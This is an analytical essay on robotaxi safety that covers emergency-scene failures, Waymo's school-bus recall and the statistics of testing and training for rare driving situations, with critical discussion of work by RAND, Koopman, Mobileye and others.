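In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" over several months of their cars getting in the way of police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven straight into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called on companies to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

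The letter gives no count and names no company. Scott's *NHTSA to robotaxi makers* reports that TechCrunch found at least six cases in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo and move it. One happened during the response to a mass shooting, and another car was blocking crews on their way to a gas explosion at a block of flats. Over the 4 July weekend, a Waymo in San Francisco drove into a junction where people were setting off illegal fireworks and ran over a lit one. Other Waymos ran out of charge while idling in gridlock and had to wait for a tow.

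The floods of November 2026 caused a simpler kind of shutdown. The Waymo on Oak Street was right to stop, but it stopped in the wrong place. The recall over police hand signals, in the same month, concerned the opposite error. An officer's signal overrides the traffic light, so a car that obeys the light can move off at the wrong moment without seeing any sign of a problem at the junction. This error could cause crashes as well as obstruction.

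Waymo's cars failed to stop for school buses. Transport Topics (2026) describes these buses and the freeway construction zones as situations human drivers commonly encounter.

These cases fit premise 1 better than the injury crashes do, because most of the reported shutdowns happened in unusual settings. But news coverage is a biased sample. Reporters write about the robotaxi that blocks a fire engine, and hardly ever about one that gets stuck behind a delivery van for three minutes. The Munich van got stuck behind stationary vehicles six times in 236 kilometres, and newspapers would not have covered any of those stops. Waymo's software is far more capable, so its ordinary shutdowns must be much rarer per mile, but we can't infer from that what share of its shutdowns are ordinary.

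The failures at emergency scenes also cast some doubt on premise 2, that unusual circumstances are too many and too varied to list. Flares, cones and flashing lights are few enough that an engineer could have listed them years ago. The details differ from scene to scene, though, and premise 2 may hold for those.

### Rare for a driver, routine for a fleet

According to the letter, emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" NHTSA calls the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for when the design is inadequate even though nothing in the car has broken.

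The scenes are rare for one driver but common across a large fleet. Suppose again that a car comes across one every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet about one a year. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week by early 2026, so at the same rate the fleet would meet about 400 a week. If the cars handled 99% of them correctly, they would still get four wrong every week, or about 200 a year.

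An event that happens once in a million miles would probably never happen to an individual driver in a lifetime. The twelve manufacturers in the early California reports might have encountered it once between them in two years, while Waymo's fleet would encounter it four times a week. That fleet keeps growing, and in September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, a record for the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

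Growth of this kind can make raw counts look alarming even if the cars are not getting worse. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. The six cars that first responders had to move should likewise be compared with the number of emergency scenes the fleet passed in that time, since six would be a lot for 100 scenes but very few for 20,000.

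A bigger fleet does not, however, change the share of driving that a circumstance takes up. One mile in 10,000 is 0.01 percent of the total, whether the fleet has ten cars or ten thousand. Premise 1 is about that share, so emergency scenes can belong to its unusual 5 percent even if NHTSA is right that they are not rare. But once a company's cars meet hundreds of these scenes a week, the company can't plausibly treat each one as a surprise.

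Part of the disagreement is about what "edge case" means. Emergency scenes could be edge cases in Koopman's sense, because the training data has too few of them, and still be a normal part of city driving, as the regulator insists.

### What a real test would need

Properly testing the 5/80 figure requires knowing how much a fleet drives in each kind of circumstance and how often it fails there. Waymo probably has most of this data, because it constantly monitors its own mileage and records every crash with a wide array of sensors. The company says that its comparison with human drivers can't go into more detail because the human data are too coarse. For example, the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. A test of the 5/80 figure doesn't need human data, because it compares the same fleet's driving in unusual and ordinary circumstances.

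The number of failures is not the main obstacle either. If unusual circumstances made up 5 percent of driving and were no more dangerous than the rest, about 9 of the 183 injury crashes should have happened in them. If the slogan were true, about 80 percent of the crashes, or 146, should have. Simple statistics could distinguish the two, and 183 crashes would be enough to estimate the share to within about 6 percentage points. Even 20 shutdowns would be enough to distinguish 5 percent from 80 percent, but not 70 percent from 80. The three serious-injury crashes are too few to show much.

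Classification is the harder part. A test would need a list of circumstances fixed in advance, defined the same way for the failures and for the driving. Suppose a crash investigator writes "rain" whenever the road is damp, while the mileage log counts only heavy rain. If 10 percent of crashes but only 2 percent of miles are recorded as "rain", rain's share of crashes is five times its share of miles. If the road is actually damp for 10 percent of the miles, that whole difference comes from the inconsistent definitions. The list would also need a rule for overlapping circumstances, such as an emergency scene on a wet night.

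Failure rates can look very different depending on whether they are measured per mile or per hour. A car creeping past a fire might take ten minutes to cover a tenth of a mile, while at 20 miles an hour it would cover more than three miles in that time. Relative to ordinary driving at 20 miles an hour, the failure rate at the fire is therefore about 33 times as high when measured by distance as when measured by time. Time seems the better measure for shutdowns, since a stationary car covers no distance. A test would also need to define a shutdown, for example as any stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane that traffic doesn't explain.

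Finally, the labels can't come only from the car. If the software fails to recognise an emergency scene, it will log the scene as ordinary driving, and any crash that follows will be counted as a failure in ordinary driving. The circumstances that the cars handle worst would then be the most likely to be mislabelled. People could label a random sample of the recordings instead, but at one mile in 10,000, a 10,000-mile sample would contain only about one mile of emergency scenes. A more practical method would be to match the cars' routes against records that others already keep, such as fire service call-outs, roadworks permits and rainfall measurements.

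## How much test driving leaves unseen

Even a perfectly labelled log covers only the circumstances a fleet has already met. Premise 2 is about the rest, which are supposedly too many and too varied to list, test or train away. Engineers test-drive cars both to show that they seldom fail and to find failures to fix. A few hundred million miles may be enough to show that a car seldom fails, but still leave nearly all of its possible failures undiscovered.

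### Miles needed to prove a failure rate

The best-known calculation is by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. If a car has probability F of failing in any one mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than F must drive far enough, without a failure, for that chance to fall to 5 percent:

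n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than only putting an upper limit on it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

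Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, applied the same multiple of three to New York's 13,437 medallion taxis. The taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one every 134 million miles. Showing that a driverless fleet had critical crashes no more often would take at least 400 million miles of driving.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive such distances before selling the cars. Waymo (2026) has since reported about 270 million autonomous miles, and at 4 million miles a week its fleet could cover another 275 million in about 16 months. But cars already in public service drove most of the reported miles, so the evidence came too late to inform the decision to release them.

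Nor does a failure rate show whether a car has a few recurring faults or thousands that each show up once.

### Two cars with the same failure rate

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gave an example of why the difference matters. Two cars each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and engineers test each car for a billion miles. The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, while the second can meet 100,000 kinds, each a thousand times rarer than any of the first car's.

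| | Short-list car | Long-list car |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between meetings with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion miles, before any repairs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds found | all 100, almost certainly | about 1,000 |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | no surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

The short-list car meets each kind about ten times. Its chance of missing any particular kind is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers will almost certainly see all 100. The long-list car has only a 1 percent chance of meeting any particular kind, which leaves about 99,000 kinds unseen after the test. Together these cause a surprise every 1.01 million miles (100 billion / 99,000), an interval only 1 percent longer than before the billion miles of testing and the thousand repairs.

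Koopman calls this limit the heavy-tail testing ceiling. Halving the long-list car's surprises would take about 69 billion miles of driving, which is more than 330 years at 4 million miles a week.

The example doesn't show which of the two cars a real one resembles, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. Ordinary software has been found to have a long list of rare faults. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation.

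The example makes testing look more effective than it is, because it assumes that every repair works and adds no new fault. According to Koopman's *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), engineers would have to restart the mileage count after every repair to rule out new faults by driving alone. The example also assumes that surprises occur independently, but Koopman and his co-authors point out in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that Halloween costumes, clock changes and storms affect many cars at once. A fleet can then fail many times before anyone has repaired the fault, as when several Waymos failed on flooded streets in San Francisco on the same November day.

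### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers can't count the kinds they have never seen, but they can estimate how often the cars will meet one. The clue is repetition. Of the 1,000 surprises in Koopman's test, the short-list car's are nearly all repeats, while only about five of the long-list car's are. The Good-Turing rule, which takes its name from the British codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this clue into an estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of everything not yet seen:

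missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose a car logs 40 odd encounters: 14 fallen cones, 9 loose dogs, 6 mattresses, 5 people directing traffic, and 6 things it met only once, such as a horse and a kite. Dividing the 6 things met once by the 40 encounters gives an estimated chance of about 15 percent that the next odd encounter will be something new.

We can treat one entry, removed from the log at random, as a stand-in for the next encounter. The other 39 will include nothing of the same kind only if that entry was one of the six singles, which has a probability of 6 in 40.

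The rule would distinguish Koopman's cars well before the end of the test. After 100 million miles, each car would have had about 100 surprises. For the short-list car, about 37 kinds of surprise would have appeared exactly once, which gives a missing mass of 37 percent. The long-list car's missing mass would be over 99 percent. This works only if the cars keep logging each kind of surprise after engineers have fixed it. Otherwise every repaired kind appears only once, and the short-list car's record looks like the long-list car's.

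The estimate concerns the chance of meeting something new, not the harm it might do. A kite and an overturned petrol tanker count equally.

One sighting is seldom enough to learn from, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the rule to all kinds with fewer than some chosen number of examples. The total probability of these kinds is the blind-spot mass, B. If the car needs five examples of each kind, B can be estimated by removing one entry, as before. A removed entry leaves fewer than five of its kind if the log had five or fewer to begin with. This is true of the five entries for people directing traffic and the six singles, which make up 11 of the 40 entries, or about 28 percent.

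Pal and colleagues then divide a system's accuracy into two parts:

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered kinds + B × accuracy on the rest

If B is 28 percent, a system that is always right on well-covered kinds of circumstances and right half the time on the rest is right 86 percent of the time overall. Better software for the well-covered kinds can't raise that figure, because the system already makes no errors on them.

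Their data comes from body-worn motion sensors and a small set of hospital records, not from driving. When they sorted one set of sensor recordings by tilt and intensity of movement as well as by physical activity, the number of kinds rose from 14 to 78, and the blind-spot mass rose too. With even finer sorting of another set, about 95 percent of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and they take the match as evidence that blind spots of this size are general. The evidence is weak, because few diagnoses could have five admissions each when only 275 are spread over so many codes, and a different sample size or a coarser sorting would have given a different figure.

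### When a catalogue counts as complete

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) examines how much data engineers need before they can call a list of circumstances complete. The researchers cut drone recordings of German motorways into three-second scenes, each containing the positions and speeds of one vehicle and up to eight neighbours. A neural network learned a fixed number of categories from 9,841 scenes and assigned each scene to the nearest category. They made three catalogues this way, with 64, 128 and 253 categories in use.

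Their test is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards when some cards are rarer than others. It has four steps:

1. Work out what share of the scenes falls into each category.
2. Add an imaginary category that the data lacks, with a small probability such as 1 in 1,000, and scale the others down to make room.
3. Draw categories at random, according to these probabilities, until every one has come up, including the imaginary one.
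4. Repeat this 100,000 times and find the number of draws that was enough in 95 percent of the runs.

A dataset with that many scenes counts as complete, with 95 percent confidence, for every category more common than the imaginary one.

With the imaginary category set at 1 in 1,000, the catalogue of 64 categories needed 3,853 scenes, the catalogue of 128 needed 29,986 and the catalogue of 253 needed 35,773. The 9,841 training scenes were more than enough for the coarsest catalogue but only about a third of what the 128-category one needed. With the imaginary category set at 1 in 100,000, all three needed about 300,000 scenes.

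The 300,000 figure again equals RAND's 3 / F, with F at 1 in 100,000, because the rarest category largely determines how much data is needed. This probably also explains the jump between 64 and 128 categories. If the larger catalogue had a category with only one of the 9,841 training scenes, that category alone would need about 29,500 scenes by the same formula.

"Complete" has a narrow meaning here, because a guarantee about categories with a probability above 1 in 1,000 wouldn't cover rarer ones. Five hundred missing categories with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each would together make up 5 percent of traffic. The network also assigns every new scene to one of its existing categories, however poorly the scene fits. If the data contain only positions and speeds, the network can't distinguish a burning lorry from any other stationary vehicle.

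### How slowly a long tail shrinks

In Koopman's example, all kinds of situation are equally rare, which is unlikely on real roads. Under Mobileye's example of a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1.25, covering the thousand most common kinds would leave about 15 percent of encounters uncovered, and covering the million most common would still leave about 3 percent.

Those figures assume that engineers are given the list in order. Cars on the road meet the common kinds repeatedly before they meet the rare ones. After a million random encounters, they would have met about 85,000 kinds, and about 7 percent of further encounters would be with a new kind. After a billion, that share would be about 1.7 percent. Each halving takes 32 times as many encounters. Learning could be even slower. In an example from Mobileye, cutting a system's errors a hundredfold takes 10^20 times as much data.

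The exponent matters here too. A hundredfold increase in encounters would reduce the Good-Turing estimate to about 40 percent of its earlier value if the exponent is 1.25, and to 10 percent if it is 2. A company with large driving logs could check the exponent fairly easily by plotting the estimate against the number of encounters, but no company appears to have published such a curve.

### Changing categories, roads and software

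Like the "5 percent of kinds" figure, all of these estimates depend on how finely scenes are sorted into kinds. The estimated missing mass is 100 percent if every scene is its own kind, because each kind then appears only once, and zero if the only kind is "driving". Roßberg and colleagues would like to use few categories because these need less data, but too few would group dissimilar scenes together. They have no reliable measure for choosing the number.

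One sensible rule would be to treat two encounters as the same kind if a single repair deals with both. Engineers would often have to attempt the repair to find out, but the rule ties the categories to something that matters for safety. It also makes premise 2 partly a claim about software. If a car learns to avoid any large object in its lane, then mattresses, sofas and fallen ladders become one kind. May Mobility's Olson hopes for this on a much larger scale when he asks for a car that can reason through new scenes.

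The roads and the software also change while the miles accumulate. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) calls the RAND paper dated and warns that every change in the surroundings and every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. Taken strictly, this means that a fleet that drove 4 million miles between weekly updates could claim only that it failed less than once in 1.3 million miles. Most updates presumably leave most driving behavior unchanged, but the developer needs evidence for this beyond the mileage itself.

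A reply in the same discussion thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong but defends the calculation as a best case. If a safety claim fails even when every past mile counts, it is certainly too optimistic. This is a good defence, and it also applies to estimates of missing mass. For example, an estimate from San Francisco's streets probably understates how much will be new to the same cars in Nashville.

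### Choosing the tests instead of waiting for them

Developers can avoid much of the waiting by staging dangerous scenes on a closed course or in simulation. Koopman's objection in 2018 was that both methods test only what somebody has thought of. Zhao and colleagues add that finishing a list of tests doesn't reveal how much risk remains. They propose measuring the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real driving:

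θ = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θₙpₙ

Here θᵢ is the chance that the car fails in a scenario of kind i, and pᵢ is that kind's share of real driving. Calculating θ requires both numbers for every kind. A car could pass thousands of staged tests and still have an unknown θ if nobody had measured how often each kind of scenario occurs or if the list left some kinds out.

Zhao and colleagues also show that testing chosen scenarios doesn't always expose more faults than ordinary driving. Suppose engineers can run 10,000 tests and have listed 100 kinds of scenario. The car has one fault, which makes it fail in 1 percent of scenarios of one kind. Dividing the tests equally gives that kind 100 tests and a 63 percent chance of exposing the fault. If the kind makes up 0.01 percent of real driving, 10,000 randomly encountered scenarios would include it about once, with a 1 percent chance of exposing the fault.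 If it makes up 10 percent of driving, they would include it about 1,000 times and would almost certainly expose the fault. The fault would also cause a thousand times as many failures on the road in the second case as in the first.

Ordinary driving is better for finding common faults, and staged tests are better for studying rare dangers that engineers have already imagined, but neither helps much with rare dangers that nobody has imagined.

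Simulation adds uncertainty because the simulator may have built-in errors, which running more simulations can't remove. In a hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4 percent. The engineers improve their simulator until they are 95 percent confident that its estimate is within 2 percentage points of the road estimate, then run 50,000 simulated scenarios. After allowing for the simulator's possible error, they estimate that the true rate is between 0.7 and 5.0 percent. The 500 road tests alone would have given a narrower range, about 1.8 to 5.0 percent.

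### How much can safely stay unseen

Koopman writes in a recent essay that safety requires catching enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, but not all of them. He thinks robotaxis are easily a decade away from that, if they can get there at all. Zhao and colleagues also want the acceptable risk to determine when testing stops.

The number of injuries caused by new kinds of encounters depends on how the car handles them as well as how often they occur. Suppose a car has an unusual encounter every 1,000 miles and 3 percent of these are of a kind it has never met, or about one every 33,000 miles. If one in 1,000 of those new encounters injures someone, they add one injury crash every 33 million miles, or about 0.03 per million miles, a small fraction of Waymo's current rate of 0.67. If one in ten does, they add three per million miles, more than four times Waymo's current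 rate and not far below the human rate of 3.77.

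## Why recorded rare cases are still hard to learn

Even when a company's training data includes a recording of a rare circumstance, almost everything else in that data is ordinary driving. Two mathematical arguments, one from Liu and Feng and one from Mobileye, suggest that the recording may therefore have hardly any effect on what the driving software learns. These arguments matter for the part of premise 2 that concerns training.

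### One useful example in a million

A neural network learns through many small changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each example in a batch of data, the training program calculates a gradient, which is the direction of change that would most improve the network's result on that example. The program averages these gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the average direction. Each batch is a sample of the data, so the average varies from batch to batch.

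Liu and Feng divide the examples into ordinary and safety-critical ones, with only a fraction 10^−r of them critical. They compare two estimates of the average gradient. One uses all n examples in the batch. The other sets every ordinary gradient to zero and still divides by n. Their theorem needs two assumptions:

- Ordinary gradients cancel out on average, so only critical examples carry information about the task.
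- Ordinary gradients are nevertheless as large as critical ones, measured by their average square.

Both estimates are then right on average, but

variance with all examples ≥ 10^r × variance with critical examples only

To prove this, let Y be one component of the gradient, μ its average and p = 10^−r the fraction of examples that are critical. The variance per example is E[Y²] − μ² when all examples are included, and pE[Y²] − μ² when the ordinary gradients are set to zero. Since μ² ≥ pμ², the second variance is at most p(E[Y²] − μ²), which is p times the first.

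If r = 6, one example in a million is critical. Including all the examples then makes the variance at least a million times larger and the typical error a thousand times larger. A batch would have to be a million times bigger to compensate. A case that is ten times rarer makes the variance ten times larger. Liu and Feng write that the variance could grow "exponentially" with rarity, but they measure rarity by r, which is already a logarithm.

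The assumption about cancelling suits Liu and Feng's example task of teaching simulated traffic to provoke a car under test, because uneventful moments contain no information about how to do that. The assumption about size is more doubtful. Liu and Feng defend it mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are random. A network that already drives well in normal traffic should have small gradients there. If those gradients shrank to a thousandth the size of the critical ones, the factor for r = 6 would be about two instead of a million. The theorem therefore describes an untrained network better than a well-trained one, unless something keeps the ordinary gradients large.

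Engineers can give rare categories more weight. According to Liu and Feng, the methods for doing this usually handle imbalances of up to about 1,000 to one, but imbalances in driving often exceed a million to one. The problem also gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer critical events to learn from.

### Noise from ordinary driving

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye suggest why gradients from ordinary driving might stay large. Ordinary driving often has several right answers, but a recording contains only one. Behind a slow van, for example, one driver overtakes and another waits. Even if a network has correctly learned that half of drivers overtake, each new recording still pushes it towards overtaking or waiting, so the gradients never die away.

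Their calculation has three steps:

1. A rare case with probability p turns up about pT times in T training steps. It pushes the relevant parameter the same way each time, so the signal grows in proportion to pT.
2. Ordinary examples push the same parameter at random. Random pushes partly cancel, so the noise grows only as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input.
3. The network can learn the case once the signal matches the noise, which takes roughly T = 1/(d·p²) steps.

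If p is one in a million and d is 1,000, a case needs about a billion steps, during which it appears 1,000 times. A case ten times rarer would need 100 billion steps and appear 10,000 times. If the calculation is right, rarer cases need more recorded examples as well as more miles of driving.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then apply this to a Zipf distribution with exponent β. If a network has learned every case down to place i on the list, the remaining error is the total probability of the cases below, which is proportional to i^(1−β). Combining this with the number of steps needed for the case in place i gives

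error ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

For β = 1.25, the error falls in inverse proportion to the 0.1 power of the amount of data. Cutting the error ten-thousandfold, from one in 100 to one in a million, would therefore take 10,000^10 = 10^40 times as much data, which Mobileye calls "a wall". For β = 2, the power is 0.25 and the same reduction would take 10^16 times as much data.

Much of this data requirement comes from the assumed list rather than from noise. With β = 1.25, meeting each necessary kind once would take 10^20 times as many encounters, and noise squares that factor.

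Mobileye presents the argument as a rigorous proof, but step 2 has a gap. The proof concerns a small artificial network with one hidden layer. Nine-tenths of its data is one common type of example, labelled by coin toss, and the rest is rare examples with fixed labels. The essay gives parameters that solve this task once a simple sign error in one of them is corrected. In that solution, each group of rare examples has its own neuron, which stays switched off for common examples. The neuron therefore gets no gradient from the common examples, so they can't change its weights.

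The essay assumes that noise builds up throughout training, but doesn't show that the neurons stay exposed to it. Noise could still slow the early stages, before the neurons specialise. The figure of 10^40 is therefore a rough estimate for plain training on artificial data, not a proven minimum, and nobody has measured its exponent in real driving. Mobileye conjectures that deeper networks would do even worse.

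Mobileye also has a commercial interest here. It competes with companies that rely on ever more data and larger end-to-end models, and it presents its own in-house tool as the way to overcome this obstacle. It accepts, however, that end-to-end learning can work.

The paper's other criticism of ordinary training doesn't depend on the proof. Training minimises the average error, and a scene with probability p adds only about p to that average, even if the car gets it wrong every time. If a car always fails when it meets a fallen motorcyclist, a human driver would find that unforgivable, but fixing the failure would barely reduce the average error because the scene is so rare.

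### The school buses of Austin

The best-documented attempt to correct a known failure concerns a fairly common situation, a stopped school bus. Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and in autumn 2025 they repeatedly filmed Waymo's cars driving past. A similar incident in Atlanta had already led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By late November the Austin district had counted 19 incidents. Topka (2025) repeated that figure in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* when she asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school times.

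According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars had long included features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

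Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses and refused to suspend service near schools.

The district recorded five more violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the update was in place, though some of those cars may not yet have received it. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24.

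In a statement to The Independent, Waymo described the session as a collection of data on "light patterns and conditions" that it was still reviewing. The cars in the next few violations may therefore have been running software that had never used the data, so those violations are weak evidence that the extra examples didn't help. Four hours in a car park is also a small sample, and it probably included few of the things that make a real bus hard to read, such as a lorry hiding half of it.

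In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doesn't accept Waymo's explanation, because many of the cars on video never visibly stopped or even slowed, so they can't have stopped correctly and then driven on. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* also describes cars that failed to stop. The counts also cast doubt on Waymo's explanation, because Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault when the district had already counted 19 incidents. Koopman suspects that Waymo switched to end-to-end learning, which he had expected to improve ordinary driving but make edge cases hard for engineers to fix. He calls this speculation, and the recall report neither confirms nor rules it out.

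At least one violation had a different cause, a remote helper's mistake. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary findings of the federal accident investigators, a Waymo stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote helper a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The helper wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Even so, the Waymo's software hadn't learned to read the signals with confidence.

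Koopman also disputes the comparison with human drivers. He counts 24 violations among about 200 local Waymos, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with roughly one per 100 for Austin's other cars. Counting per car exaggerates the gap because robotaxis drive much more. Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 cars drives 4 million miles a week, which is nearly 70,000 miles per car per year, almost six times what a typical person drives. Per mile, Waymo's violation rate is closer to twice that of other cars. Most of the 24 violations came before the update had reached every car, so this comparison neither disproves nor supports Waymo's claim about the updated software.

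The problem lasted into the spring. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further violation on 25 March. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to examine whether the recall had worked, and said most of the incidents had happened after the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That period includes the summer holidays, and a citation usually needs a camera, but the cars may well have eventually improved.

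The case suggests that a failure can be easy to identify and still take months to repair, even when dozens of recordings of it exist. It is poor evidence for a curse of rarity, because school buses are common, the rule is strict, and Waymo says the fault came from a change to software that had previously behaved correctly.

A company can keep its cars away from a problem while it works on a repair, as Waymo did in two other recalls in 2026. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps after its cars were found to slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. It also restricted freeway driving after the incidents in closed construction zones. Koopman wanted cars kept away from school buses too, whose stops and timetables the district already knew. Liu and Feng include such restrictions among their remedies, since a car has less need to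 learn about dangers it seldom meets. However, the restrictions reduce the service, and floods are harder to plan around than school buses because they don't follow a timetable.

### Changing the mix

Both mathematical arguments assume that rare cases are as rare in the training data as they are on the road, but developers can include them more often. By Mobileye's own formula, raising a case from one in a million training examples to one in 1,000 cuts the steps needed to learn it by a factor of a million. The figure of 10^40 applies to a company that collects more data without raising the share of rare cases.

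Mobileye's proposal, which it calls scenario boosting, is a systematic way to change the mix. In classical boosting, a training program repeatedly gives more weight to the examples that a model gets wrong. One mislabelled image can derail this, because the model can never get it "right" and the program keeps increasing its weight. Mobileye therefore gives weight to whole scenarios instead:

minimise over θ the maximum over s of the average loss on G(s)

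Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s is a scenario such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and G(s) produces variations of it. The maximum selects the scenario the model handles worst, and averaging over that scenario's variations keeps a single bad label from dominating.

Mobileye uses an in-house program called Meteor to search a library of driving footage. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, has written a description of about 120 words for each clip and scored the clip on such things as rarity and visibility. Meteor examines a failure and proposes a cause. In Mobileye's example, the driving model seems to give a pedestrian too little weight unless the head, torso and legs are all visible. Meteor then searches the library for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the driving model does much worse than average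 on the matching clips, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds those clips to the training data. If the library has too few clips, a generative model makes artificial ones, including versions of the same scene at night or in snow.

This is a sensible response to both arguments, and it could work well for partly hidden pedestrians, who surely appear thousands of times in millions of hours of driving. But Mobileye doesn't report how many failures Meteor has found, how many of them retraining fixed, or whether the fixes made performance worse elsewhere.

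The method can also boost only a limited number of scenarios at once. If half of the training examples go to boosted scenarios at one in 1,000 each, there is room for 500. Under Mobileye's Zipf distribution, covering 99 percent of failures would mean fixing about 57 million kinds. Even if those kinds shared all the training equally, each would get one example in 57 million, far rarer than the original one-in-a-million case. Boosting them in turn would help only if the model didn't forget the earlier ones. The best hope is that kinds overlap enough for a model trained on a few hundred scenarios to handle thousands of similar ones.

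### Collisions on demand

Simulation can supply rare failures that no fleet has recorded. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 study with Torc Robotics, a simulated car cuts in front of a driverless lorry while artificial noise shifts the position at which the lorry's software perceives the car. Random noise produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours.

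The researchers then used two methods that search for harmful noise:

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0 | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6 percent | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1 percent | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary, which is rewarded for using probable noise to cause a collision. It caused a collision in nearly every run, but it tended to repeat a single pattern, and its noise was much less probable than the noise from diffusion-based sampling. Diffusion-based sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far, then repeats the process. It found only nine collisions, but they were more varied, and their noise was about as probable as random noise. In four of the nine, the lorry could not have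 braked hard enough to avoid the car, so only five count as failures of the planning software.

Finding nine collisions where random testing found none is a real gain. However, the study covers only one kind of manoeuvre and one kind of disturbance, which the researchers chose. An adversary that can only shift a car's apparent position cannot produce a police officer's hand signal. The collisions could serve as training data, but the researchers measured how well their methods find failures, not how well the planner learns from them.

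Other researchers generate images. In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) keep the vehicle in a photograph and use an image generator to replace everything around it with fog, glare, snow or a dust storm. They steer the generator towards scenes that make an object detector fail. About 6.6 percent of the images caused an error, such as missing a car or detecting an aeroplane that wasn't there. Some errors persisted when the researchers changed the car's colour or the season, which suggests a consistent weakness. A few images contained unnatural objects or text, and a detector trained on them might learn to handle the generator's artefacts instead of real fog.

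### Drawing on knowledge from outside driving

People learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, as Liu and Feng observe, and they don't first need to see many examples of a rare event such as a fallen motorcyclist. Liu and Feng hope that models with better reasoning could do something similar by combining sensor data with general expectations about how the world works. They consider large language models and vision-language models promising for this, but warn that such models can hallucinate, meaning that they produce confident statements with no basis.

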